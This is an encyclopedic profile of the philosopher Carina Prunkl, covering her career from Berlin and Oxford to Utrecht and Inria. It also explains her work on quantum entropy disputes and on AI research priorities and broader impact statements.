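# Carina Prunkl: from philosophy of physics at Oxford to AI ethics and governance

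## Education and posts, from Berlin to Oxford, Utrecht and Inria

Carina Prunkl is a philosopher who works on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence. She trained as a physicist in Berlin, then moved to Oxford, where she wrote on entropy and quantum theory before turning to AI. In her own research, she is known mainly for her work on AI and human autonomy, meaning a person's effective capacity to act on beliefs, values, motivations and reasons that are in some important sense their own. She is also a lead writer, with Stephen Clare, of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of tasks.

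### Physics and the philosophy of physics

Prunkl took her bachelor's and master's degrees in physics at Freie Universität Berlin. She then took a taught master's (MSt) in philosophy of physics and a doctorate (DPhil) in philosophy at Oxford. Her staff page from a later post at Utrecht University lists the same four degrees. She also holds a certificate in data science and AI from Le Wagon, a coding school.

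Philosophy of physics studies what physical theories mean and whether their central concepts are coherent, often where physicists can calculate well without agreeing on the answers. For example, physicists agree on the predictions of quantum theory but disagree about what the world must be like if those predictions are true. Each proposed answer is called an "interpretation" of the theory. Philosophers of physics also study entropy, which in the physics of heat changes in a reversible process by the heat exchanged divided by the temperature. Several candidate definitions describe this quantity at the level of atoms, and they differ in concept and sometimes in numerical value.

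Her main collaborator in these years was Christopher Timpson, a philosopher of physics at Brasenose College, Oxford, who had published a book on quantum information theory in 2013. Their first joint paper, *On the thermodynamical cost of some interpretations of quantum theory* (Prunkl and Timpson, 2017), dates from June 2017, when Prunkl was at Balliol College, presumably still as a doctoral student. It answers a claim that certain interpretations imply that extra heat is released, so that an experiment could distinguish them from their rivals. The paper came out the following year in a journal for the history and philosophy of modern physics, according to Timpson's publication list in *Chris Timpson*.

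In their second joint paper, *Black Hole Entropy is Thermodynamic Entropy* (March 2019), Prunkl and Timpson argued that black holes have entropy in the ordinary sense that applies to steam engines. The text refers to "the previous chapter", so it probably began as part of a longer work, presumably her doctoral thesis. In 2023 Timpson still listed the paper as a preprint.

### The Future of Humanity Institute and its Centre for the Governance of AI

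By the time of the black hole paper, Prunkl had two affiliations. One was with the Black Hole Initiative at Harvard, where physicists, astronomers and philosophers study black holes together, and the other was with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had hired people to think about the future of civilisation. She was still publishing on physics while at the Institute. *On the Equivalence of von Neumann and Thermodynamic Entropy* (Prunkl 2018), which she wrote alone, defends a 1932 argument about the entropy of quantum systems, and its revised text also carries the Institute's address.

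The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Its researchers studied humanity's long-run prospects, including the risk of extinction and the dangers of advanced AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe led one of its groups, the Centre for the Governance of AI. On 27 January 2020, Dafoe and Prunkl presented the Centre's work at Oxford's Ethics in AI seminar, both as members of the Institute. The recording, *2a. AI Governance and Ethics* (Dafoe and Prunkl, 2020), is a good guide to how the people around her understood the field.

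Dafoe gave "governance" two meanings. In the descriptive sense, it covers everything that shapes how decisions are made, including laws, policies, institutions, norms, computer code and infrastructure. Dafoe's example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which can be read as a stark theory of AI governance because it predicts who will make the decisions. The normative sense adds the question of how decisions about AI could be effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptable.

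AI ethics is the study of which uses and effects of AI are right, fair or harmful, and of what people owe to those whom the systems affect. Dafoe thought it differed from AI governance less than the two names suggest. On his account, both can be narrow, dealing with one system in one setting, such as a program that helps a court or a bank decide a case, or broad, taking in lost jobs, the health of democratic debate and the risk of nuclear war. He thought that the broad versions cover the same problems but differ in emphasis and tools. The Centre's researchers relied on social science and policy analysis, and they paid particular attention to competition between states.

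Dafoe used privacy as one example. European governments may want strict privacy rules but also fear that these would leave Europe with no AI companies able to compete with American and Chinese ones. In the United States, companies facing regulation can argue that China will win if the government restrains them. Privacy regulation therefore becomes a matter of foreign policy as well as domestic ethics.

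Dafoe divided the Centre's research agenda into four parts:

- the technical landscape, meaning the present state of AI and where it is likely to go;
- politics, where the Centre had done most of its work so far;
- "ideal governance", the question of what institutions a society should want;
- near-term policy advice for governments, universities, laboratories and firms.

The projects behind this agenda were varied. Miles Brundage had led a report on malicious uses of AI that discussed deepfakes when they were still a technical curiosity. A survey found that Americans most trusted university researchers and the military to develop AI in the public interest, and trusted Facebook much less. A historian was studying twentieth-century attempts to put bomber aircraft and nuclear materials under international control.

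Prunkl led the second part of the seminar and began with her own project on whether AI systems may affect human autonomy. She argued that the project was needed because autonomy had begun to appear everywhere in ethical guidelines for AI, yet there was little academic work on the subject, even though philosophers had long thought about autonomy. The project, which later became her best-known work, was therefore under way by January 2020, before she took a post at an ethics institute.

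She also spoke about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had at first released only in part because it feared misuse. She had entered a title about the ethics of autonomy and AI to see whether the model would write her abstract, and it produced a passage on the moral responsibilities of robots. She was interested in the dispute that the partial release had caused among machine-learning researchers, who were used to publishing their work openly.

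The other strand of her work in this period, most of it co-written, was about how researchers should choose and check what they do. She and Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, examined the labels "near-term", for AI ethics work on present systems and harms, and "long-term", for work on advanced systems or distant effects. With Carolyn Ashurst, Markus Anderljung, Dafoe and others, she studied the broader impact statement, a passage in a research paper on the work's likely effects on society. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS first required these statements in 2020. Ashurst, Anderljung and Dafoe came from the Institute and its governance group.

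Neither Oxford body still exists in the form Prunkl knew. The Centre for the Governance of AI left the university in 2021 and became an independent non-profit. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. By the institute's own account, the Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from hiring and raising money for several years before it closed.

### The Institute for Ethics in AI and Jesus College

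Prunkl's next post was a research fellowship at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which also belongs to the philosophy side of the university. Oxford announced the Institute in 2019, as part of a large gift to its humanities departments from the American financier Stephen Schwarzman. The Institute covers a different range of subjects from Bostrom's group, which had developed around questions about the far future and catastrophic risk. The Institute's staff include philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists and sociologists, who work on subjects such as privacy, criminal justice, social care and whether machines could have minds.

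She was also a Junior Research Fellow at Jesus College. Oxford colleges offer these fellowships to early-career scholars, who often hold them alongside a university post. The principal of Jesus College, the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, is also one of the Institute's senior scientists.

In May 2023 Prunkl was still at Oxford. OxTalks, the university's events listing, lists her as a speaker at two events that month. The first was an online panel on AI systems, their impacts and accountability, with speakers from OpenAI and Harvard among others. At the second, she and the philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown gave a talk titled "Noise: A Flaw in Algorithmic Judgement?". The title plays on a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about noise in human judgement, meaning unwanted variation between decisions that should be the same. Prunkl has continued to work on consistency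 in automated decisions since.

In these years Prunkl also worked with Carmen Mazijn and Vincent Ginis, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, on ways of detecting bias in algorithms. She continued to work on the philosophy of physics as well. *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?* (Robertson and Prunkl 2023), written with the philosopher of physics Katie Robertson, addresses the old suspicion that thermodynamics is really a theory about human beings and their limited point of view. It appeared in *Philosophy of Science*, one of the discipline's main journals, in December 2023, when Prunkl had been working on AI for more than four years.

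### Utrecht, then Inria

Prunkl moved from Oxford to Utrecht University in the Netherlands, probably after the Oxford events of May 2023, to become Assistant Professor for Ethics of Technology. At Utrecht she worked on algorithmic fairness, autonomy and what the university calls community governance. According to an undated notice for a talk, *Autonomy and AI*, she still taught AI governance at Oxford and kept her Harvard affiliation. The notice lists her as a professor, but Utrecht University's title, assistant professor, is more exact.

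Utrecht University still listed Prunkl on its staff pages in November 2025, and other profiles repeat that affiliation, but by February 2026 she was a researcher at Inria, the French national research institute for digital science and technology. She was part of the REGALIA project, where researchers develop methods and software for auditing the algorithms of online platforms. These let regulators test a ranking or pricing system from the outside, without relying on the company's description of it.

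Alongside her Inria post, Prunkl lists a senior research fellowship at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, though her formal status there is a little unclear. In August 2026 the institute's *Institute team* page had no entry for her, but it named her in the entry for Leslye Dias Duran, a postdoctoral fellow who works with her and the computer scientist Jun Zhao on CHAILD, a project on children's agency in the age of AI. Prunkl is a co-investigator on the project, which is funded by UK Research and Innovation, the British public research funder. She was therefore clearly still working with Oxford in the summer of 2026.

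She describes her main research interests as agency, autonomy and human oversight. In one current project, she asks what meaningful human oversight and control of general-purpose AI systems would require. Another is about the science of evaluation, including specifying the problem a test should address. In a third, she treats AI as a kind of bureaucratic decision-maker. Officials follow rules but also use discretion, and citizens expect them to treat like cases alike. Prunkl asks what happens to the legitimacy and accountability of such decisions when a machine makes them.

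Prunkl's most recent collaborators came through the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) at the head of more than 100 contributing experts. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and the governments that met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the series. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) list her affiliation as Inria and Clare's as independent. A lead writer drafts and coordinates for a large group, so the report's conclusions are not evidence of Prunkl's own views in the way that her papers on autonomy are.

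### Advisory work

Prunkl has also advised public bodies and companies on putting responsible AI into practice. Utrecht University lists three public bodies among them: the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), the British Ministry of Defence and the British embassy in Mexico. It also lists Digital Catapult, a British agency that helps firms adopt new digital technology, and the Global Association for Risk Professionals, a membership body for financial risk managers.

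Prunkl was an ethics advisor to Digital Catapult, and she sits on the advisory committee for the risk association's programme on risk and AI. The university says only that she has engaged with the ministry and the embassy, which could mean anything from a single workshop to a long advisory relationship. At Oxford she also served on the steering committee of the Humanities Cultural Programme.

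## Two disputes about entropy in quantum theory

As a philosopher of physics, Prunkl joined two disputes about how to count entropy when someone measures a quantum system. They involve two quantities that are both called entropy and a principle that links information to heat.

### Two entropies and Landauer's principle

In a reversible process, meaning one gentle enough to run equally well backwards, a system's thermodynamic entropy changes by the heat it absorbs divided by its temperature. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system never falls, so no engine can run in a cycle and do nothing except turn heat from a single source into work. When a gas of N particles expands to twice its volume at a constant temperature T, its entropy rises by Nk ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and ln 2 is about 0.69. Squeezing the gas back takes NkT ln 2 of work, and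 the same amount of energy leaves the gas as heat.

The mathematician John von Neumann introduced the other quantity, −Tr ρ ln ρ, in his 1932 book on the foundations of quantum mechanics. Here ρ is the density operator, which describes a quantum system as a mixture of states, each with a probability. For fully distinguishable states with probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on, the formula becomes −(w₁ ln w₁ + w₂ ln w₂ + …). A system in one definite state has zero von Neumann entropy, and an even mixture of two such states has ln 2. A superposition counts as one definite state, so particles whose spin is an equal superposition of up and down have zero entropy. Once someone measures which way each spin points, the particles form an even mixture. Physicists multiply von Neumann entropy by k to compare it with thermodynamic entropy.

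In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed what is now called Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. A single molecule in a box divided by a partition can serve as the bit, with "left" for 0 and "right" for 1. To reset the bit to 0 without knowing where the molecule is, one removes the partition and pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule must be on the left. The push takes kT ln 2 of work, which ends up as heat in the surroundings.

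Prunkl and Timpson warn against the common interpretation that forgetting produces heat. Someone who removes the partition, waits and puts it back also loses the old value of the bit, but no heat flows. They prefer a version of the principle in which the minimum heat depends only on how far the system's von Neumann entropy falls. Randomising a bit does not lower that entropy, while resetting a random bit does.

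### Von Neumann's thought experiment

Von Neumann supported his formula with a thought experiment, which most later writers have read as an argument that it gives the thermodynamic entropy of a quantum gas. He imagined N quantum systems, each shut in its own small box, with the boxes flying about in a large container like the molecules of a gas. A heat bath keeps everything at temperature T. In the version that Prunkl uses, each system is a particle with a spin. With equal weights, every particle starts in an equal superposition of up and down, and the cycle runs as follows:

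1. Measure the spin of every particle. Half turn out up and half down, so the gas is now an even mixture.
2. Attach an empty container of the same volume V, and separate the two kinds of particle with membranes that let one kind through and block the other. The moving walls slide together at a fixed distance, so the gas does no work and exchanges no heat. The up particles end up in one container and the down particles in the other.
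3. Compress each half of the gas from V to V/2 at constant temperature. This takes NkT ln 2 of work in all, which passes into the bath as heat and raises the bath's entropy by Nk ln 2.
4. Turn all the spins back to the original superposition, which is a reversible operation without heat, and remove the wall between the containers.

Every step after the measurement is reversible, so the total entropy of the gas and bath cannot have changed. The bath gained Nk ln 2, so the gas must have lost the same amount. The restored gas is in one definite state and has zero entropy, so it must have had an entropy of Nk ln 2 just after the measurement. This is the value von Neumann's formula gives for N particles in an even mixture. Von Neumann concluded that the measurement itself had produced the entropy.

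The philosopher Orly Shenker objected to this argument in 1999, claiming that the two entropies fall at different steps. She held that von Neumann entropy falls at the separation, when each container holds particles in one definite state, while thermodynamic entropy falls only at the compression. Leah Henderson replied in 2003 that the separation only correlates each particle's spin with its position and leaves the overall uncertainty unchanged.

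In 2006 Shenker and Meir Hemmo raised a narrower objection, about a gas of one particle. In a large gas, about half the particles are on each side, so nobody needs to check where they are. With a single particle, they argued, someone must find out which container is empty before compressing it. Pushing a wall through empty space takes no work and releases no heat, so the thermodynamic entropy stays constant through the whole cycle. But the von Neumann entropy rises by ln 2 at the spin measurement. They held that it falls again when someone locates the particle, on interpretations in which a measurement makes the quantum state collapse to a single outcome. They concluded that the two entropies are different quantities. For larger gases, they said, the match improves with the number of particles but would be exact only with infinitely many, which no real gas has.

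### Prunkl's reply and Szilard's engine

In her reply, published in *Philosophy of Science* in 2020, Prunkl first points out that the extra measurement is redundant. Someone has already measured the spin, and after the separation a particle with spin up is on the left and one with spin down is on the right, so the existing record is enough to locate it. The redundancy would be harmless if Hemmo and Shenker treated the two measurements alike, but on their account the spin measurement raises the von Neumann entropy and the location measurement lowers it. She attributes the difference to an unstated assumption, which is that they describe the particle after the first measurement as someone who has not seen the result would, and after the second as someone who has.

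Her second criticism concerns Hemmo and Shenker's claim that the measuring device can return to its ready state without giving off heat. Prunkl grants this and changes one step of their cycle. She lets the particle push the partition into the empty side and lift a weight, instead of compressing that side. This is the one-particle engine that the physicist Leo Szilard described in 1929. As it pushes the partition, the particle draws kT ln 2 of heat from the bath and turns it all into work. If the device then resets without giving off heat, the cycle can repeat and yield unlimited work from a single source of heat, which the second law forbids.

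The faulty step is the assumption that the device can be reset without dissipating heat. At the end of the cycle the device is in one of two distinct states, "left" or "right", and no unitary operation (the reversible change that an undisturbed quantum system undergoes) takes both to the same ready state. A second device could record which state the first is in, but then the second would need resetting too. Eventually, a reset must dissipate the heat that Landauer's principle requires.

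This also shows where the missing entropy went. Prunkl distinguishes the entropy of the particle alone from its conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains given the device's record. For the one-particle case with equal weights, the sums are:

| Entropy of | Before the location measurement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| the particle alone | k ln 2 | k ln 2 |
| the device alone | 0 | k ln 2 |
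| particle and device together | k ln 2 | k ln 2 |
| the particle, given the device's record | k ln 2 | 0 |

Only the conditional entropy falls, and Prunkl argues that Hemmo and Shenker mistook it for the particle's entropy. The joint entropy is the relevant quantity for thermodynamics, because the particle and device together have no correlations with anything outside. It stays the same during the measurement, just as the thermodynamic entropy does.

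The point about the reset is mathematical and hard to dispute. The charge of breaking the second law needs further argument, since it assumes that the law applies to a single particle. Hemmo and Shenker have doubted this elsewhere, though they set the doubt aside in their 2006 article. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton have questioned Landauer's principle itself. Prunkl answers that the engine would deliver work on every cycle, not just through an occasional lucky fluctuation. It would therefore break even a weakened second law that forbids only reliable gains.

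### Chua and Sheridan on what von Neumann showed

Chua (2023), in *Does von Neumann Entropy Correspond to Thermodynamic Entropy?*, also rejects Hemmo and Shenker's argument but argues differently. Chua agrees with Prunkl that Hemmo and Shenker are inconsistent about the particle's state, which is mixed after the spin measurement and should stay mixed after the location measurement. Chua explains that a mixed state describes what to expect from many systems prepared in the same way. An observer who finds one particle on the left learns only about that particle, since the next one prepared in the same way could still turn up on either side.

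Prunkl and Chua disagree about whether thermodynamics applies to a single particle. Prunkl assumes for the sake of argument that it does, as Hemmo and Shenker had. Chua holds that it does not, and so concedes that the two entropies fail to correspond in that case but denies that this matters. Part of Chua's argument is that a reversible process must stay close to equilibrium throughout, and the random fluctuations of one particle are too large to allow this, as Norton has argued. James Clerk Maxwell wrote in 1878 that small groups of molecules continually violate the second law.

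Chua also claims that the entropy changes in Hemmo and Shenker's cycle do not balance, because the particle's entropy rises as it expands into the second container and a single particle has no entropy of mixing to offset the rise. This objection seems weaker than the point about fluctuations. In von Neumann's set-up the walls move together at a fixed distance, so it is not clear that the particle expands against anything.

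Chua replies that an approximate match should be enough for large but finite gases. Statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat by the motion of particles, also agrees exactly with thermodynamics only in the limit of infinitely many particles, and physicists do not reject it for that. Chua adds that von Neumann's argument works in both directions. The spins end the cycle as they began, so the von Neumann entropy must also return to its starting value, which it does only if the drop in thermodynamic entropy during the compression counts towards it.

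Sheridan (2020), in *A Man Misunderstood*, objects to the whole debate, including an earlier version of Chua's paper. Sheridan concludes from von Neumann's text that von Neumann never claimed his entropy was the thermodynamic one, but meant to match it with the Gibbs entropy, a quantity from statistical mechanics that depends on the probabilities of a system's possible states. On this reading, von Neumann's "gas" is an imaginary collection of copies of one system, and he takes the laws of thermodynamics as premises. Later in the same chapter, von Neumann defines a separate "macroscopic" entropy for an observer with coarse instruments, which Sheridan takes to be his counterpart of thermodynamic entropy.

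In Sheridan's view, Prunkl came closest to seeing this, because she notes in an appendix that von Neumann would treat even a single particle as a collection of N copies. Sheridan regrets that Prunkl did not base her case on this, and asks whether Prunkl's objection to the free reset also defeats von Neumann's argument, whose last step restores the gas without heat. The two operations differ, because von Neumann's containers each hold particles in one known state, which a unitary operation can rotate into any other, while Hemmo and Shenker's device could be in either of two states. Sheridan's question applies more strongly to the apparatus that first measured the spins, since von Neumann leaves it out of his calculation.

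If Sheridan is right about the history, Prunkl's reply defends a claim that von Neumann did not make, though it still answers Hemmo and Shenker on the physics.

### Do some interpretations of quantum theory produce heat?

The other dispute is also about whether entropy belongs to the measured system or to whatever records the result. In *Thermodynamical cost of some interpretations of quantum theory*, Cabello, Gu and colleagues (2016) sorted the interpretations into two types. On "type I" interpretations, properties of the measured system itself determine the probabilities of the outcomes. These include Bohmian mechanics, in which a wave guides particles that always have positions, and the many-worlds interpretation, in which every outcome happens in some branch of the world. On "type II" interpretations, such as the Copenhagen interpretation, the probabilities concern an observer's experience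 of the system. Most physicists and philosophers think that no experiment could decide between the two types. Cabello and colleagues argued that heat could, if the experimenter can choose measurements at random and independently of the system, the system has limited memory, and Landauer's principle holds.

Their example is a qubit, a quantum system with two distinguishable states. An observer repeatedly measures it, choosing at random each time between two incompatible measurements, called z and x. A z measurement leaves the qubit in state 0 or 1, and an x measurement leaves it in state + or −. If the qubit's own properties fix the probabilities of the outcomes, those properties must change whenever the measurement changes. If its memory is also limited, it must overwrite the old properties.

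To find out how much it overwrites, suppose that the latest measurement was z and left the qubit in state 0. There is a probability of 1/2 that it was already in state 0, because a repeated z measurement always gives the same answer. It was in state + with probability 1/4 and in state − with probability 1/4. It cannot have been in state 1. The uncertainty about the earlier state, in bits, is therefore

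½ × log₂ 2 + ¼ × log₂ 4 + ¼ × log₂ 4 = ½ + ½ + ½ = 3/2.

By Landauer's principle, the qubit should release at least (3/2)kT ln 2 of heat per measurement, or about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. This minimum grows without limit as the observer adds possible directions of measurement, because with 2ⁿ directions the qubit erases more than n bits each time. Cabello and colleagues suggested that an experiment with two trapped ions could in principle test for the heat.

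Prunkl and Timpson accept the arithmetic but deny that the heat comes from the qubit. Once the random measurements are under way, the qubit's density operator is the same even mixture before and after each one. Its von Neumann entropy does not change, so Landauer's principle does not require it to release any heat.

Prunkl and Timpson's counterexample is a toy model by the physicist Robert Spekkens, which Cabello and colleagues had themselves listed as type I. They picture it as a particle in a square box with four quarters. An upright partition between left and right represents a z measurement, and a level partition between top and bottom represents an x measurement. The box has room for only one partition at a time, so when the level one replaces the upright one, the particle can move between left and right and the earlier result is lost. The particle would always have a definite position,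 yet a mechanism could swap the partitions at random for ever without any heat flowing.

Heat appears once an agent keeps a record. Even a memory cell can serve as the agent. In each round it must record which partition is in place and which side of it the particle is on. Clearing two memory cells every round releases two bits' worth of heat. An agent that can consult the previous round's record releases less, because half the time the partition has not changed and the particle must still be on the same side. The average is then 1 + ½ = 3/2 bits, the figure that Cabello and colleagues found. Prunkl and Timpson compare this to the heat released by recording a series of coin flips with a limited memory, and add that the same heat would arise on a type II interpretation. Their explanation also fits the way the heat grows with the number of directions, since an agent needs n bits to record which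 of 2ⁿ directions came up.

### The 2019 reply

In *The thermodynamical cost of some interpretations of quantum theory*, Cabello, Gu and colleagues (2019) stood by their result. They said they had never meant to rule out Bohmian mechanics or many worlds, to which the result does not apply because both violate its assumption of limited memory. Bohmian mechanics includes a continuous field, and in many worlds the system splits at each measurement. They concluded that every type I interpretation must give the measured system access to infinite memory.

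They had exempted both interpretations in 2016, but Prunkl and Timpson had discussed the exemption and found it unconvincing. Most of the Bohmian wave does not influence what a given particle does next, and in the many-worlds interpretation each branch would still contain a system with finite memory. Both sides agree that these two interpretations produce no extra heat, but they disagree about why.

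Cabello and colleagues also denied that the box is a type I model. They argued that it produces no physical output and that, because the particle keeps moving at random within its region, no prior state settles the probabilities. Keeping both partitions in place between measurements would provide such a state, but they calculated that the particle's exact position would then matter, and storing a continuous position takes unlimited memory. This is their best objection, since the counterexample needs a type I model, but it is in tension with their own decision to class Spekkens's model as type I.

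Their last objection was that the box allows perpetual motion. If measuring produced no heat, one could alternate between the two measurements until the particle reached a chosen state, then extract work from it and start again. But something has to check each outcome to determine when to stop, and Prunkl and Timpson attribute heat production to such a recorder.

The two sides still disagree about which entropy belongs in Landauer's principle. Prunkl and Timpson use the density operator for every interpretation, including those that add further properties to the quantum state. Cabello and colleagues hold that on a type I interpretation one may count the underlying properties directly, which allows a larger minimum heat. They gave the same answer to E. Davidsson's 2018 master's thesis at Stockholm University. Davidsson had confirmed their calculation but, like Prunkl and Timpson, used the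 density operator to calculate the heat. Prunkl and Timpson explain the figure of 3/2 bits more simply, since they derive it from the observer's records without assuming anything about what is inside the qubit.

### Black holes as heat engines

In *Black Hole Entropy is Thermodynamic Entropy*, Prunkl and Timpson make an argument that does not appeal to information. Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had argued in the 1970s that a black hole has an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon, partly because information is lost inside it. Prunkl and Timpson instead imagine a black hole in a box of radiation with a piston. Black holes cool when they absorb energy, but if the box is not too large, the hole and the radiation can settle at a stable common temperature. Together they can then go through the cycle of an ideal heat engine. When the radiation loses entropy, the hole must gain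 it, by an amount that matches Bekenstein and Hawking's formula. The argument assumes Hawking radiation, covers only non-rotating holes and ignores gravity's pull on the radiation and the walls of the box. Wüthrich (2017), in *Are black holes about information?*, welcomed an early version as a thought experiment "unclouded by statistical and informational notions". Corbeel and De Haro (2026), in *Black Holes are about Quantum Information*, cite the paper in support of the view that black holes exchange heat as ordinary bodies do, though they defend a role for quantum information in explaining how black holes evaporate.

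## Setting priorities in AI research and checking it for harm

Prunkl's papers on how AI researchers should choose their work and check it for harm grew out of two disputes, one over research priorities and one over a new conference rule.

### The "near-term" and "long-term" labels

In the late 2010s, people who worried about AI disagreed about whether to focus on existing systems or on more advanced ones that might come later. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides presentists and futurists. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 that fear of superhuman machines distracted people from discrimination by algorithms already in use, a view many presentists shared. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Futurists such as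 Bostrom replied that an AI able to end humanity would matter far more than anything present systems could do.

Baum wanted people on both sides who cared about AI's effects on society to work together and win over colleagues who pursued AI only for its intellectual interest. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, also proposed to bridge the two communities.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought that the labels were part of the trouble. Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by date, as those society already faces, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly with much more advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone found four separate dimensions behind the two words:

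- **capabilities**: whether research deals with present AI or much more advanced systems;
- **impacts**: whether it deals with immediate effects on society or distant ones;
- **certainty**: whether the effects are well understood or speculative;
- **extremity**: whether it covers effects of every size or gives priority to the very largest.

All four are matters of degree. "Long-term" might refer to capabilities or impacts, while certainty and extremity are closer to people's reasons for choosing a topic.

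They illustrate the confusion with an exchange from 2016. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni denied that superhuman AI threatened humanity and cited a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out in a reply that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. They suggest that the idea of two opposed camps leads people to guess at each other's views and miss the real disagreement.

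Prunkl and Whittlestone also drew a chart with capabilities on one axis and impacts on the other. They placed the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of present systems, in the corner for present capabilities and near-term impacts. The Centre for the Governance of AI worked mostly on the distant impacts of both present and advanced systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research among the medium- and long-term impacts of present and somewhat more advanced AI, an area they thought others had neglected.

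They recommended that researchers specify what they mean by "near-term" or "long-term", state the assumptions behind their priorities, and try to understand why others have different priorities. They praised Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for being open about its focus on extreme risks, but thought he could have explained the choice better.

### Lasting inequality as a test case

One question they wanted more people to study was whether injustice caused by present algorithms could lead to lasting or even irreversible inequality. The capabilities already exist, since police forces and courts use such systems, but the impacts may be decades away. There is good evidence of biased predictions, but much less that they lead to permanent inequality, so it is also uncertain how extreme the harm would be. The old labels make this question easy to overlook because people tend to link present algorithms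 with immediate effects and advanced AI with distant ones.

Prunkl and Whittlestone do not explain how the inequality would become permanent. Carmen Mazijn, Prunkl's later co-author, told VUB, the Brussels university where she took her doctorate, about one possible route. If police use AI to decide which streets need more patrols, the extra patrols detect more offences there, and the new records strengthen any bias the system began with. University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes a broader route, in which biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in much greater inequality.

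Prunkl and Whittlestone's impacts axis has no units, so two people could place an issue at the same point and still disagree by a factor of a thousand about how long its effects would last. A patrol system that keeps a district poor for forty years does serious harm, but a city can scrap it. Someone worried about human extinction may be thinking of centuries or even millions of years. To persuade them, Prunkl and Whittlestone would need to identify a harm that would resist correction for far longer, and concentrated power is a better candidate than biased patrols.

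Clearer terms also cannot settle a dispute over values. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that some disagreements are moral, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim than future people. Others are factual, such as how fast AI will advance, and evidence can help with those. They add that someone who puts the worst off first will probably work on fairness or social justice, but not necessarily. The same person might work on preventing catastrophes instead, because they think an early death is the worst fate of all or fear a future in which huge numbers of people suffer as badly as the poorest do now.

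Baum had noticed a similar irony in how people apply the principle that all lives count equally. It leads some to fight racial bias and others to neglect it for the sake of far more numerous future lives. He expected people to keep disagreeing about which impacts matter most, as they do in ordinary politics, and to look for compromises. That seems right, especially because the two sides compete for the same money and attention.

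The division persisted after the 2020 paper. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ethics in AI Seminar* (2021), Rosie Campbell of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, described separate clusters of people focused on social justice, on the long-term future, and on simply advancing science. In 2026 the first two groups still hold different values, but they are less clearly divided by which technology concerns them. Language models have become everyday products, so the misuses of GPT-2 that OpenAI feared in 2019, such as fake news and cheating in coursework, are now present harms. The general-purpose systems that Prunkl now studies raise questions for both groups, from unfair treatment today to whether people could control more capable versions.

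### Broader impact statements

A well-chosen topic can still lead to harmful results. When NeurIPS introduced broader impact statements, it asked authors to discuss bad effects as well as good ones. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues assessed this requirement in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Their co-authors included the AI safety researcher Jan Leike and Helena Webb, who studies responsible technology at Oxford. All six authors except Webb had some connection to the requirement, because they had helped write an unofficial guide to the statements, and NeurIPS linked to it.

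They compared the rule with three older kinds of check. Institutional review boards are the committees that approve research on human subjects.

| Check | Research covered | Effects considered | Good or bad effects | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS statement | all but very theoretical work | broad | both | late |
| Institutional review boards | human subjects | those of the research process | both | early |
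| Some other computing conferences | varies | those of the research process | both | late |
| Research funders | all | broad | mainly good | early |

The NeurIPS rule was unusually wide in scope, but it applied when researchers submitted a paper, after they had finished the project. A review board or a funder can step in earlier and change the plan.

Prunkl and colleagues group the possible benefits into anticipation, action, reflection and coordination. On anticipation, they point out that technical researchers know the limits of their own methods and may foresee a use or a failure before regulators do. Early warning helps people take action by giving other researchers time to look for a fix and governments time to make policy. Regular reflection on consequences might lead researchers to choose different projects. A large collection of statements would help with coordination by showing where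 the field agrees about risks and where experts from other disciplines could help.

They were at least as concerned about the risks. Statements might be vague, biased or too speculative. A paragraph by a computer scientist might give the impression that predicting social effects is easy, or reassure readers who ought to be worried. Researchers might come to resent the exercise or treat it as a formality. It might also divide the field along political lines.

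An earlier British experiment gave them reason for concern. A public funder had asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their proposed projects, including risks to society. Most listed minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, the applicants said they lacked guidance and felt unqualified for the task. Those who did better had brought in specialists from other fields.

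Prunkl and colleagues trace the likely failures to several causes. The task is hard, particularly for basic research with many possible uses. NeurIPS had not explained exactly what the statements were for or how reviewers would judge them. Writing a statement takes time away from the paper, and employers may not want their staff to publicise risks.

Their remedies fall into four groups:

- **Transparency**: organisers should explain the purpose of the statements and how reviewers assess them.
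- **Guidance**: authors need examples, training and access to ethics experts. Too much prescription, though, would produce boilerplate.
- **Incentives**: reviewers could assess the statements with outside help, and conferences could award prizes for good ones.
- **Deliberation**: the field should collect data on the results, debate them in public and look for ways to protect researchers who disclose risks.

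They did not assume that all this would work, and thought a conference should keep the rule only if its benefits outweighed its costs.

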